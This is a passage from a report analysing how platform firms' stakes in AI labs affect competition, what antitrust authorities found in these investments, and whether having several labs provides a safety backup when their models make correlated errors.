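The harm is smaller if the merged firm can use the newcomer's model for some of its work. But if it has learned enough about its own model, it may use that model for everything, even where the newcomer's would serve customers better. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish access to rival models from use of them. Microsoft offers models from several labs in Copilot, for example, but that would matter little if its software sent nearly every task to MAI.

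Owning Gemini saves Google a licence fee on every search that uses AI, and its engineers gain experience with one family of models. But if another lab pulled far ahead, Google would have the most work to redo.

### Owning shares in rivals

Amazon has a stake in two competing labs, an arrangement called common ownership. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets out a general way to analyse such holdings, which separates an owner's financial interest (its claim on a company's profits) from its control over what the company does.

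Suppose an investor controls one airline and receives 10% of a rival's profits. If the first airline raises its fares, some of its passengers switch to the rival, and the investor gets 10% of the profit the rival gains. The investor therefore wants higher fares than if it owned only the first airline. An investor with the same financial interest but no control over either airline would also want higher fares, but couldn't set them.

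张 reports that Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI, though Amazon declined to comment on the size of the stake. If a dollar of profit moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would gain 14.6 cents through its Anthropic stake and lose 5 cents through its OpenAI stake, for a net gain of 9.6 cents. Investing in OpenAI therefore cut Amazon's financial incentive to favour Anthropic by about a third.

The 9.6-cent gain depends on how one counts Anthropic's shares. If all of Amazon's notes converted, its stake would rise to 23.6% and the gain to 18.6 cents. If one includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, Amazon's present stake is nearer 11% and the gain about 6 cents.

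The same subtraction works for other firms. The figures for Microsoft and Nvidia use estimates from March 2026, before both bought more Anthropic shares.

| Platform firm | A dollar of profit moves from | To | The firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic | 9.6 cents |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Nova | 85.4 cents |
| Google | Anthropic | Gemini | 86.6 cents |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI | About 22 cents |
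| Microsoft | OpenAI | MAI | About 77 cents |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | OpenAI | About 1 cent |

These sums leave out computing sales, resale fees and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Even so, a platform firm's own models appear to be a much larger source of conflict than its shares in competing labs. Amazon would gain about nine times as much from moving a dollar to Nova as from moving it between the two labs. Nvidia's shares give it almost no reason to care which lab wins.

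Common ownership also gives Amazon a share of the losses from a price war. If OpenAI and Anthropic each lost $50 of profit by cutting prices, Amazon would lose $9.80 through its shares, but it would still come out ahead if lower prices raised its cloud profit by more than that. In the example of complements, the cloud business gained far more than $9.80 from competition, so a stake of this size wouldn't have changed its preference for competition.

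But a cloud company may care about how labs compete as well as how hard. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer that sells two competing firms access to its model and fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). When the firms compete harder on price, they gain less from a better product and have less reason to buy fine-tuning. This can reduce the developer's profit and even raise the firms' profits. Stronger competition on quality always raises the developer's profit and lowers the firms' profits.

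With a cloud company in the developer's role and labs in the customers' role, the result suggests that the cloud company should prefer labs to compete by training better models rather than by cutting prices. The analogy is loose, but research already makes up most of Anthropic's spending on computing. A platform firm could favour having several labs and still not want a price war among them.

### The airline evidence

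The best-known evidence that common ownership weakens competition comes from American airlines, whose shareholders include many of the same investment funds. In 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that fares tended to be higher when the airlines on a route had more owners in common.

Their measure builds on λ, the weight each airline puts on a rival's profit relative to its own. For each airline and each of its rivals on a route, they multiply the two market shares by λ, then add up the results. If two airlines each have half the market and a λ of 0.2, the total is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. If λ were 1, each airline would care as much about its rival's profit as its own, and the two would behave like a monopoly.

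Because the measure combines ownership with market shares, it can change even when nobody trades stock. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone argued that changes in market share, not ownership, explained the measure's link with fares. They tested this by holding each airline's market share at its level in a single quarter.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects…”*, found a flaw in that test. When an airline left a route, their critics set its market share to zero without raising the other airlines' shares. If one of three equal airlines leaves, this cuts the measure by two-thirds, even if ownership is unchanged. The test therefore still reflected changes in market structure.

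Azar and colleagues then followed only the airlines present on a route in two successive quarters, so that only changes in ownership could change the measure. In data from 2001 to 2014, a rise of 0.1 in the corrected measure was associated with fares about 0.6% to 0.8% higher. That answers this criticism, but it doesn't show how shareholders got airlines to charge more. O'Brien (2019) had already objected in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* that the evidence was poorly connected to theory, and that economists hadn't settled how ownership turns into control.

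Who the owner is also seems to matter. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* reports that common ownership within the airline industry was associated with higher fares, while common ownership that also spanned other industries was associated with lower fares. Fares were lower with common ownership by the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and higher with common ownership by other shareholders. One explanation is that an investor who also owns companies that buy plane tickets loses money when fares rise.

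Amazon resembles both kinds of owner because it holds shares in two competing labs and also sells computing to customers who would buy more of it if models were cheaper. The airline studies therefore don't show whether Amazon's holdings would raise or lower prices.

### What an owner without votes can do

Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. In Salop and O'Brien's terms, Amazon and Google have a financial interest without formal control. If votes were the only way to influence a company, their shares would not affect Anthropic's prices.

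But Amazon can help one lab at another's expense through its own decisions about computing and sales, without persuading Anthropic's managers to do anything.

A platform firm's most powerful way to favour one lab over another may be its allocation of new machines. In a shortage, a lab that gets its capacity six months early can train a model or serve customers while its rival waits. Anthropic warned its investors about this kind of favouritism. Contracts limit it for capacity a lab has already booked, but the platform firm has more freedom over extra capacity, repairs and early access to new chips.

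A marketplace can also steer demand. Amazon could list one model first in Bedrock, make it the default or write the instructions for new customers around it. Routing software would be more effective, because customers might never notice which model it chose. In Besanson's analysis, a company favours its own products more when customers pay little attention and outsiders can't check the routing. Besanson treated Microsoft as having no foundation model of its own, but Microsoft has since moved some features of its apps to MAI, so it now has a model to favour.

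Funding conditions are another source of influence. According to Rijo, Google's revenue targets for Anthropic can cover $30 billion of funding. The targets give Google some power without any votes, but they are an odd way to weaken competition, because a lab that must reach a revenue target has a reason to sell harder, including to customers who might otherwise buy Gemini.

Finally, a cloud company could use what it sees of both labs' prices to price its own models just below theirs. It could also discourage discounts by promoting whichever lab kept its prices up. Nothing in the public contracts shows that Amazon or Google has done either.

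A gain of 9.6 cents on the dollar is a weak reason for Amazon to take such risks with either lab. OpenAI has agreed to use Trainium, and its technology brings customers to AWS. If OpenAI found that Amazon was delaying OpenAI's machines to help Anthropic, it could send future orders elsewhere.

### Who should want more labs, and who fewer

Whether a platform firm should want more labs depends mainly on where it makes its profit and where a lab's lost customers would go.

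| Kind of platform firm | Should want more labs when | Should want fewer, or weaker, labs when |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cloud, weaker models (Amazon) | It can keep computing prices above cost and labs pay for their own research | Its own models become good enough to win most of the customers that other labs lose |
| Frontier model and a smaller cloud (Google) | It needs outside buyers for its chips, or doubts that its own model will lead | Its model has a clear lead and rivals can't get computing elsewhere |
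| Large interest in one lab (Microsoft) | That lab threatens to raise its prices or sell directly to the firm's customers | It has long-term rights to the leading lab's technology and a share of its revenue |
| Chip designer with few models of its own (Nvidia) | More labs mean more buyers, especially buyers without their own chips | Price competition leaves labs unable to pay for research |

Nvidia has the simplest interest. If Google won outright, much of the world's AI work could move to TPUs, and Nvidia would lose orders whatever happened to its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. It should therefore want several strong labs outside Google. If Nvidia gave scarce chips to a struggling lab when a richer one had offered to pay more, that would be good evidence of this preference.

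Amazon's choices would reveal most about whether it wants weaker rivals if its own Nova models improved. Amazon could keep offering Claude and GPT on equal terms, or it could start reserving new machines for Nova even though outside labs would pay more for them. Reserving the machines would show that Amazon wanted weaker rivals, but merely promoting Nova would not, since any company might promote its own brand. Offering to give up income in return for exclusive rights to Claude would be another sign, because Amazon would be paying to keep the model off other clouds.

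Copilot's routing can show whether Microsoft will accept a worse product in order to depend less on outside labs. Microsoft would be making that trade if it sent difficult tasks to its own MAI models when its tests showed that Claude or GPT did them better. Sending easy tasks to MAI is weak evidence of this, because it also saves money.

Google's contract with Anthropic runs until July 2033. If Gemini took a clear lead before then and computing power were still scarce, Google would gain the most from delivering machines late or keeping its newest TPUs for itself. If it delivered on time and sold Anthropic more than the contract required, it would give up a chance to weaken its rival.

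## What antitrust authorities examined in these investments

Google sells computing power to Anthropic, competes with it and owns 13.4% of it. Since 2023, antitrust authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have examined several arrangements like this and blocked none. Most reviews considered only whether the investment legally counted as a merger, so the authority did not have to decide whether it harmed competition.

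### When a minority stake counts as a merger

American law has the lowest threshold for intervention. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars a company from buying any amount of another company's stock, however small, if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The closest precedent involves the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. In 1957, about forty years after du Pont began buying the shares, the Supreme Court ruled that the stake had given du Pont an illegal advantage over other suppliers. The Act exempts purchases made solely for investment, but Amazon would struggle to use that exemption because its investment in Anthropic is tied to a cloud contract.

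American authorities usually hear about large deals in advance, because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires buyers to report purchases of voting shares worth more than about $130 million and wait before completing them. Non-voting shares are exempt, whatever they cost. Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, and according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, this structure has historically kept such deals out of formal merger review. The authorities could still sue over the purchase.

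The reporting rules are also lenient about claims on profits. An investor in an unincorporated business has to report only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the business closes. Microsoft's original claim on OpenAI's profits was roughly 49%. A slightly larger share could have required a filing, though the companies may have had other reasons for choosing that figure.

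The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives an investor "material influence", meaning the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without controlling it. More than 25% of the votes is normally enough. The CMA may also look at holdings of 15% or more, and occasionally at smaller ones if the investor has a board seat or an important contract with the company. The deal must also be large enough. Until the end of 2024, either the target needed UK sales of more than £70 million or the two companies together had to supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK. The sales threshold is now £100 million.

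Of the authorities that examined these investments, the European Commission requires the most investor influence before it can review a stake as a merger. The investor must gain "decisive influence", such as a veto over the budget or the choice of senior managers. In 2014, the Commission proposed extending its powers to smaller stakes, but it later dropped the proposal.

If Amazon waived the 12% cap and converted all its convertible notes into non-voting shares, its stake in Anthropic would rise from 14.6% to 23.6%. Amazon still wouldn't have to file in the US, though its holding would be about as large as du Pont's was. In the UK, the CMA would have to rely on Amazon's contracts to show material influence, because the shares would give Amazon no votes. In the EU, Amazon would still lack decisive influence, so the conversion would not count as a merger.

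The cap therefore doesn't mark a legal boundary in any of the three places. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive it for the flotation, which suggests that the cap mainly protects Amazon. Amazon might have to defend its stake in court, which gives it a reason to keep the stake small. It may also want to avoid accounting rules, often triggered at about 20% ownership, that would make it report part of Anthropic's profits and losses as its own.

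Google also has a cap, set at 15% according to court documents reported by Fortune. The CMA may start to examine a voting stake at the same level, but the shares Google holds have no votes, and the match may be a coincidence.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

According to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024), Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wanted to know whether cloud companies were demanding board seats, exclusive deals or required spending on cloud computing in return for their investments.

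In January 2024, the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment in total, according to the FTC's announcement of the study's results.

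Agency staff published those results a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They found some version of everything Khan was looking for, though not in every partnership. Both labs had promised to spend heavily on their investors' services. Microsoft had held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, and one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Some contracts gave a cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment. At least one effectively stopped a lab from releasing a new model itself before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The lab also couldn't keep a much better model for its own service to attract customers.

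The study is valuable mainly because staff could read internal documents. Staff removed the company names, so outsiders can't tell which company wrote what. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. At least one company had said publicly that it negotiated its investment and its cloud contract separately, but staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked.

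Other documents described what a cloud company could learn from a partnership. One called a partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI data centres would need. Another described a cloud company's partnership as a "bridge" until the company's own model was competitive. Executives at a cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for both their own model development and their partner's.

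One cloud company also wanted to make sure that a major lab wasn't training only on a competitor's chips. This is the closest any company in these documents comes to wanting more than one supplier of anything, and nobody in the published passages argues for having several labs. The companies wanted customers, knowledge and a use for their hardware, much as the terms of the later investments suggest.

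### Computing, switching and secrets

FTC staff identified three possible problems. Cloud companies that invest in AI labs might keep scarce computing power for their own partners, labs might find it too hard to switch to another provider, and the companies might use what they learned about a lab to compete with it.

The evidence on access to computing dates from a time of shortage. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding machines. A cloud company that shares in a lab's profits has an extra reason to serve that lab first, which raises the foreclosure problem again. But a cloud company with no stake in any lab might also have put its largest customers first.

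Switching cloud providers is slow even when both sides want it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests the move was still going on 17 months later. A lab that uses a chip available only from Amazon or Google has to change its chips and its cloud at the same time to switch providers.

The evidence on sensitive information is more specific. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. In one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and a respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another document discussed the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research.

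This problem also affects labs that a cloud company has not invested in. At least one cloud company tracked how often customers chose its own models over other developers' models and used the figures in business decisions. Amazon could see such figures for any lab on Bedrock without owning shares in it, so selling the stakes would not remove that advantage.

Some of the contracts have changed substantially since FTC staff studied them. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, so the exclusivity that worried the FTC has largely gone. Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, have grown. Public reports at the time of the study put them at a minimum of $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. By November 2026, they totaled at least $231.3 billion, about 33 times as much.

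Amazon's first $4 billion investment came with a promise from Anthropic to spend the same amount on AWS over five years. The April 2026 investment would cover less than a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend in return, but Anthropic now has far more to lose by leaving AWS.

### How far the study goes

FTC staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and said the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work. To measure it, they would have needed evidence from companies outside the study, such as labs without a cloud investor. They chose the three partnerships because they were the largest, so being in the study is not itself a sign of wrongdoing.

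Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the staff's report because the documents were informative. But he called its section on possible problems speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a year's study of three partnerships was too narrow to support broad conclusions about the industry.

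Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance. He said the agency had to make sure large companies didn't blunt that challenge by controlling AI developers.

Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* called the study a "nothing-burger". That is too dismissive, since a competition authority would want to know about a plan to train on a partner's outputs. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, more cautiously called the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

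### Five British reviews and two European ones

The CMA reviewed five arrangements between platform firms and AI developers. It published its decisions between May 2024 and March 2025.

| Arrangement | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: outside merger law | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but allowed | Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much |
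| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside merger law | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside merger law | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside merger law | Microsoft had influence but had not moved up to control |

Only the Inflection decision was about competition. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, and paid to use its technology. The CMA ruled that acquiring a team and its know-how can count as a merger, even if the buyer acquires little else. It then allowed the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users in the UK.

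The OpenAI decision was the least reassuring for Microsoft. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but by the time the inquiry began it was too late to review that deal. The CMA could open a new review only if Microsoft had since moved from influence to control. It looked closely at November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and Microsoft helped to bring him back. It decided that Microsoft still didn't control OpenAI, but said that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

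The European Commission reached a similar result on OpenAI in June 2024. It found that Microsoft hadn't gained lasting control, so merger law didn't apply, and it examined the exclusive terms in the contract instead. It considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger, but the deal was below the EU's size thresholds. Several member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway. They withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled in the case of the biotechnology company Illumina that the Commission couldn't accept requests from countries with no power to review a deal themselves.

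### The forced sale that the Justice Department dropped

The most direct threat to a platform firm's stake in an AI lab came from a case about web search. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly. That November, the US Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. The department reasoned that people might ask a chatbot instead of searching, and that Google shouldn't own part of the alternative.

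Anthropic opposed the sale, telling the court that losing Google as an investor would lower its value and help larger competitors. In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped the demand, saying that a forced sale might have unintended consequences for a fast-changing industry. It asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments. The judge's ruling on remedies that September also let Google keep Chrome.

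The department decided that forcing a sale of the stake might do more damage than leaving it in place, though it never said that the stake was harmless. A sale would have put about 14% of Anthropic on the market at once, and almost all buyers with that much money also sold computing or competed with Anthropic.

### Where the inquiries stood in late 2026

By late 2026, authorities had shifted their attention from the stakes to the investors' cloud businesses. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK cloud spending and recommended that the CMA consider special rules for both. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should come under the Digital Markets Act, its stricter law for the largest platforms, and aimed to finish in about a year. In the US, the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late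 2024 that included its cloud and AI businesses, and was questioning Microsoft's competitors in early 2026.

The FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, 2026, the day the company filed its prospectus. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes a safety investigation, so the demand is not evidence that the FTC has returned to the question of who owns Anthropic's shares.

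Khan, who left the FTC in 2025, returned to that question in the week of the IPO. Lichtenberg reports that she told Axios the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. She is right that the conflict exists, and Anthropic warns of it in its prospectus. But a conflict of interest is only a motive to behave badly, and proving harm would require evidence that Amazon or Google had acted on it.

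To test whether these investments have harmed competition, an authority could compare how long labs with and without a cloud investor waited for the same machines in 2023, and what they paid. It could also check whether Amazon changed its plans for Nova after seeing which customers used Claude. No authority has published either analysis. The reviews therefore support the claim that these stakes might harm competition, but don't establish whether they have.

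Anthropic may also now be large enough in the UK for a British review. The CMA did not pursue Amazon's investment in 2024 because Anthropic was too small there. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and if just 0.5% of that came from British customers, it would be about £125 million, above the new threshold. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon's contracts give it material influence over Anthropic even though Amazon has no votes in the company, a question the CMA avoided in 2024.

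### Did the platforms' money create rivals?

Platform firms say their investments have increased competition. Microsoft told the CMA's inquiry that buying a small part of a startup promotes competition and is nothing like a merger. On this view, ChatGPT might not have existed without Microsoft's investment, and OpenAI might have had no challengers if Amazon and Google had not invested in other labs.

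Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Defends Partnerships With Amazon, Google* (2024), saying that two large backers gave the company more independence than OpenAI had with one. That fits the earlier bargaining example, but it is an argument for a second investor and has little bearing on whether either investor should also sell competing models.

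The platforms' money mattered, since Anthropic's computing bills in early 2025 far exceeded its revenue. FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for both labs. One company in the study believed that only a few developers could keep advancing, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way for them to get enough machines.

It is harder to show that nobody else would have paid. By 2026, other investors were offering Anthropic a much higher price than Amazon paid. The case that Amazon and Google were indispensable is stronger for 2023, when Anthropic was small and unproven. The same machines might have gone to other developers. If a cloud company turned startups away in 2023 while its partner trained a large model, its investment strengthened one competitor and may have deprived the market of several others.

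Even if the labs needed the money, they may not have needed to accept all the terms. A lab needs chips to train a model, but it doesn't need to show its supplier weekly revenue figures or hold back a new model until the supplier's cloud is ready. FTC staff couldn't tell whether the labs could have obtained money and computing without accepting the other terms. The defence is therefore much stronger for the investments than for the exclusivity and information rights that came with them.

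### Does merger law itself produce several labs?

Merger law may also help to explain why platform firms own parts of several labs instead of the whole of one. Suppose buying a lab outright would be worth 100 to a cloud company. There is a 50% chance that an authority will block the purchase, which would cost the company 20 in fees, delay and compensation. On average, trying to buy the lab is worth

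0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40.

The company could instead buy non-voting stakes in two labs without a review. Each stake is worth 25 to it, for a total of 50, so it buys the stakes. If the chance of a block fell to 40%, trying to acquire a lab would be worth 52, and the company would prefer that. In this example, a modest change in how strict the authorities are determines whether the market has two independent labs or a lab owned by a cloud company.

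Platform firms seem to design their investments with the authorities in mind. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, while American, British and European officials were examining the partnership. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and both have agreed to caps. In the FTC's documents, some companies recognised that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, while others were less keen on the idea. FTC staff redacted much of that discussion, so the published version doesn't show how much antitrust risk influenced these views.

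The labs had their own reasons to stay independent. Anthropic's founders and its trust can prevent a takeover even if antitrust authorities would allow one. Price is now an obstacle too, since few companies could pay $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. Antitrust law explains why a platform firm might prefer a small stake to a purchase, but not why Amazon bought a second stake, because a single non-voting stake would have avoided review just as well. Amazon's reasons for buying the second involved customers, chips and hedging.

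The same law can also reduce the number of labs. In 2024, Microsoft hired the chief executive of Inflection, Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, and Google hired the chief executive of Character.AI in a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. All three startups had been developing their own models. They kept their names, but the platform firms got the people they wanted without having to buy the startups. The CMA's ruling on Inflection makes such hiring riskier in the UK, but a platform firm that wants to avoid a merger review can still either help a lab grow or hire its best people.

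## Does having several labs provide a safety backup?

Platform firms' money has helped keep several strong labs going, and merger law has given those firms a reason not to buy the labs outright. One argument that this makes AI safer is that the labs can back each other up, like spare systems on an aircraft. That comparison combines four possible benefits, each of which depends on its own conditions.

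| Possible benefit | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Service continues if a lab fails or withdraws a model | Another lab's model can do the job, has machines to run on and doesn't share the fault |
| The labs' safety research is more varied | The labs study different problems or try different methods, and share what they learn |
| Labs catch each other's mistakes | They can test models early enough to matter, and they look for things the maker missed |
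| No single lab holds decisive power | The labs are close in ability, and different people control them |

Having several labs does the most for continued service, varied research and cross-testing when the labs fail in different ways. It could still provide a check on power if every lab's model made the same mistakes, because that check depends on who controls the models.

### The chance that every lab fails at once

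Suppose each of three labs has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose 30% of each lab's failures come from something that hits all three together, such as a flaw in a training method they all use. Each lab's 10% then splits into a 3% chance of a shared failure and a 7% chance of a failure of its own. The chance that all three fail is about

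0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0303,

or 3%, which is 30 times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

Engineers call one fault that disables several supposedly independent systems a common-cause failure. For n labs, the formula is

P ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Q is the chance that any one lab fails, and β (beta) is the share of its failures that have a common cause. With Q at 10%, the chance that every lab fails is:

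| Share of failures with a common cause | Two labs | Three labs | Ten labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3% |

If 30% of failures have a common cause, going from three labs to ten barely reduces the risk that every lab fails. Halving that share to 15% while keeping three labs would cut the risk to about 1.6%. These figures apply only to harm that requires every lab to fail. Extra labs add risk when one lab's failure is enough to cause harm.

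The formula comes from nuclear engineering. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, trace its history to the 1960s, when aerospace engineers began calculating how faults in parts combine to disable a system. The nuclear industry borrowed their methods. A 1975 reactor safety study tried to include shared failures, but a critic at the Rand Corporation called its method of quantifying them "extremely weak." Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model the same year.

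The model is popular because it needs only one number beyond the ordinary failure rate, but it assumes that a shared cause disables every system. More detailed models allow for a fault that hits two systems out of three. A flaw in Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, might affect Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google.

Engineers estimate β from failure records collected at many nuclear plants, but they still have to judge whether two parts that failed at about the same time had the same cause. Stott and colleagues found that the estimates also depend on how the plants test their equipment, which makes them risky to reuse for spacecraft. AI has only a handful of frontier labs and a few years of history, so the 30% here is only an illustration.

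### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that if several people wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a simpler arrangement for some of its wing controls, running two separately written programs and disconnecting the system if they disagreed.

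Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

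Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Working at different universities didn't protect the students from making the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. By chance alone, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

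The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that 180 degrees works too. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder, and they didn't blame the instructions. A programmer who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory made several of the shared mistakes.

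Knight and Leveson concluded that backups may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Their experiment tested only short programs, of about 1,000 lines at most, that solved a single problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

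Butler and Finelli raised a more general problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. When a system must almost never fail, no practical number of tests can show that its versions fail independently. Finding a joint failure that happens once in a billion runs would take about a billion runs, and nobody can rerun the AI industry even ten times.

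N-version programming has become attractive again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Whether those versions fail independently depends on how similar the models are.

### Do different labs' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covers more than 350 models, using two public sets of results, one with 349 models and the other with 71. In the 71-model set, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. In the 349-model set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

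In the smaller set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Accuracy had a much larger effect. The estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. A safety backup would normally use the best models, whose errors are the most alike.

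Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models should agree more often than if they guessed at random. If the answer key also contains errors, as it may, the best models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike in their mistakes than they are.

The study also doesn't give a value for β. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas β concerns how often a shared cause makes them fail. Multiple-choice errors may also be a poor guide to dangerous behaviour.

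Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes closer to a backup. In it, 20 employers have the same job opening, and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If each employer ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each used a language model picked at random from a group of 20, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is reasonable, because some applicants are a bad fit and any good judge would reject them. But a qualified applicant whom one model ranks too low can't count on another model to rank them correctly.

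The causes of this similarity are hard to separate. Labs train on much of the same public text and use similar model designs, and developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. In the larger set of results, models with the same basic design agreed on their errors about 8 points more often. But the study also found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, even though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer choosing a backup may therefore not know what its two models have in common.

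### Keeping the service running

If Anthropic withdrew Claude tomorrow, the insurer could use GPT to answer its claim letters through the same Amazon account. This would work as long as the insurer had already tested GPT on those letters and GPT didn't have the fault that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude.

The other labs would also need enough spare machines to serve the failed lab's customers. Suppose three labs each do 90 units of work on machines that can handle 100. If one lab stops, its customers need 90 units, but the other two labs have only 20 to spare. This constraint matters when computing is as scarce as it was in 2026. If the lab fails but its data centres still work, cloud companies can run another lab's models on the same machines. They could do so fastest where both labs already use the same chips, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with Trainium, but a fault in those chips could then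 affect both labs.

A good backup can improve safety by making it less disruptive to switch off a faulty model. For example, a hospital that had already tested a second model would have less reason than one with no alternative to press the lab or a regulator to leave the faulty model running.

Using two labs doesn't help if a supplier they both depend on fails. On October 20, 2025, a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia data centres for more than 14 hours. Perplexity, an AI search service that lets subscribers choose among several labs' models, depended on AWS and stopped working, so subscribers couldn't use any of those models through it.

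A month later, ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable for many users at the same time. Both used Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company attributed the failure to a configuration file that had doubled in size and crashed its software. OpenAI and Anthropic had done nothing wrong, and neither model had changed.

Outages of this kind last hours, and engineers can see them happening. A shared fault in the models could last much longer, because a model that gives wrong answers usually keeps running. Running Claude on three clouds reduces the insurer's risk from an outage but not from the model's mistakes, which are the same on every cloud.

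### Are the labs studying different dangers?

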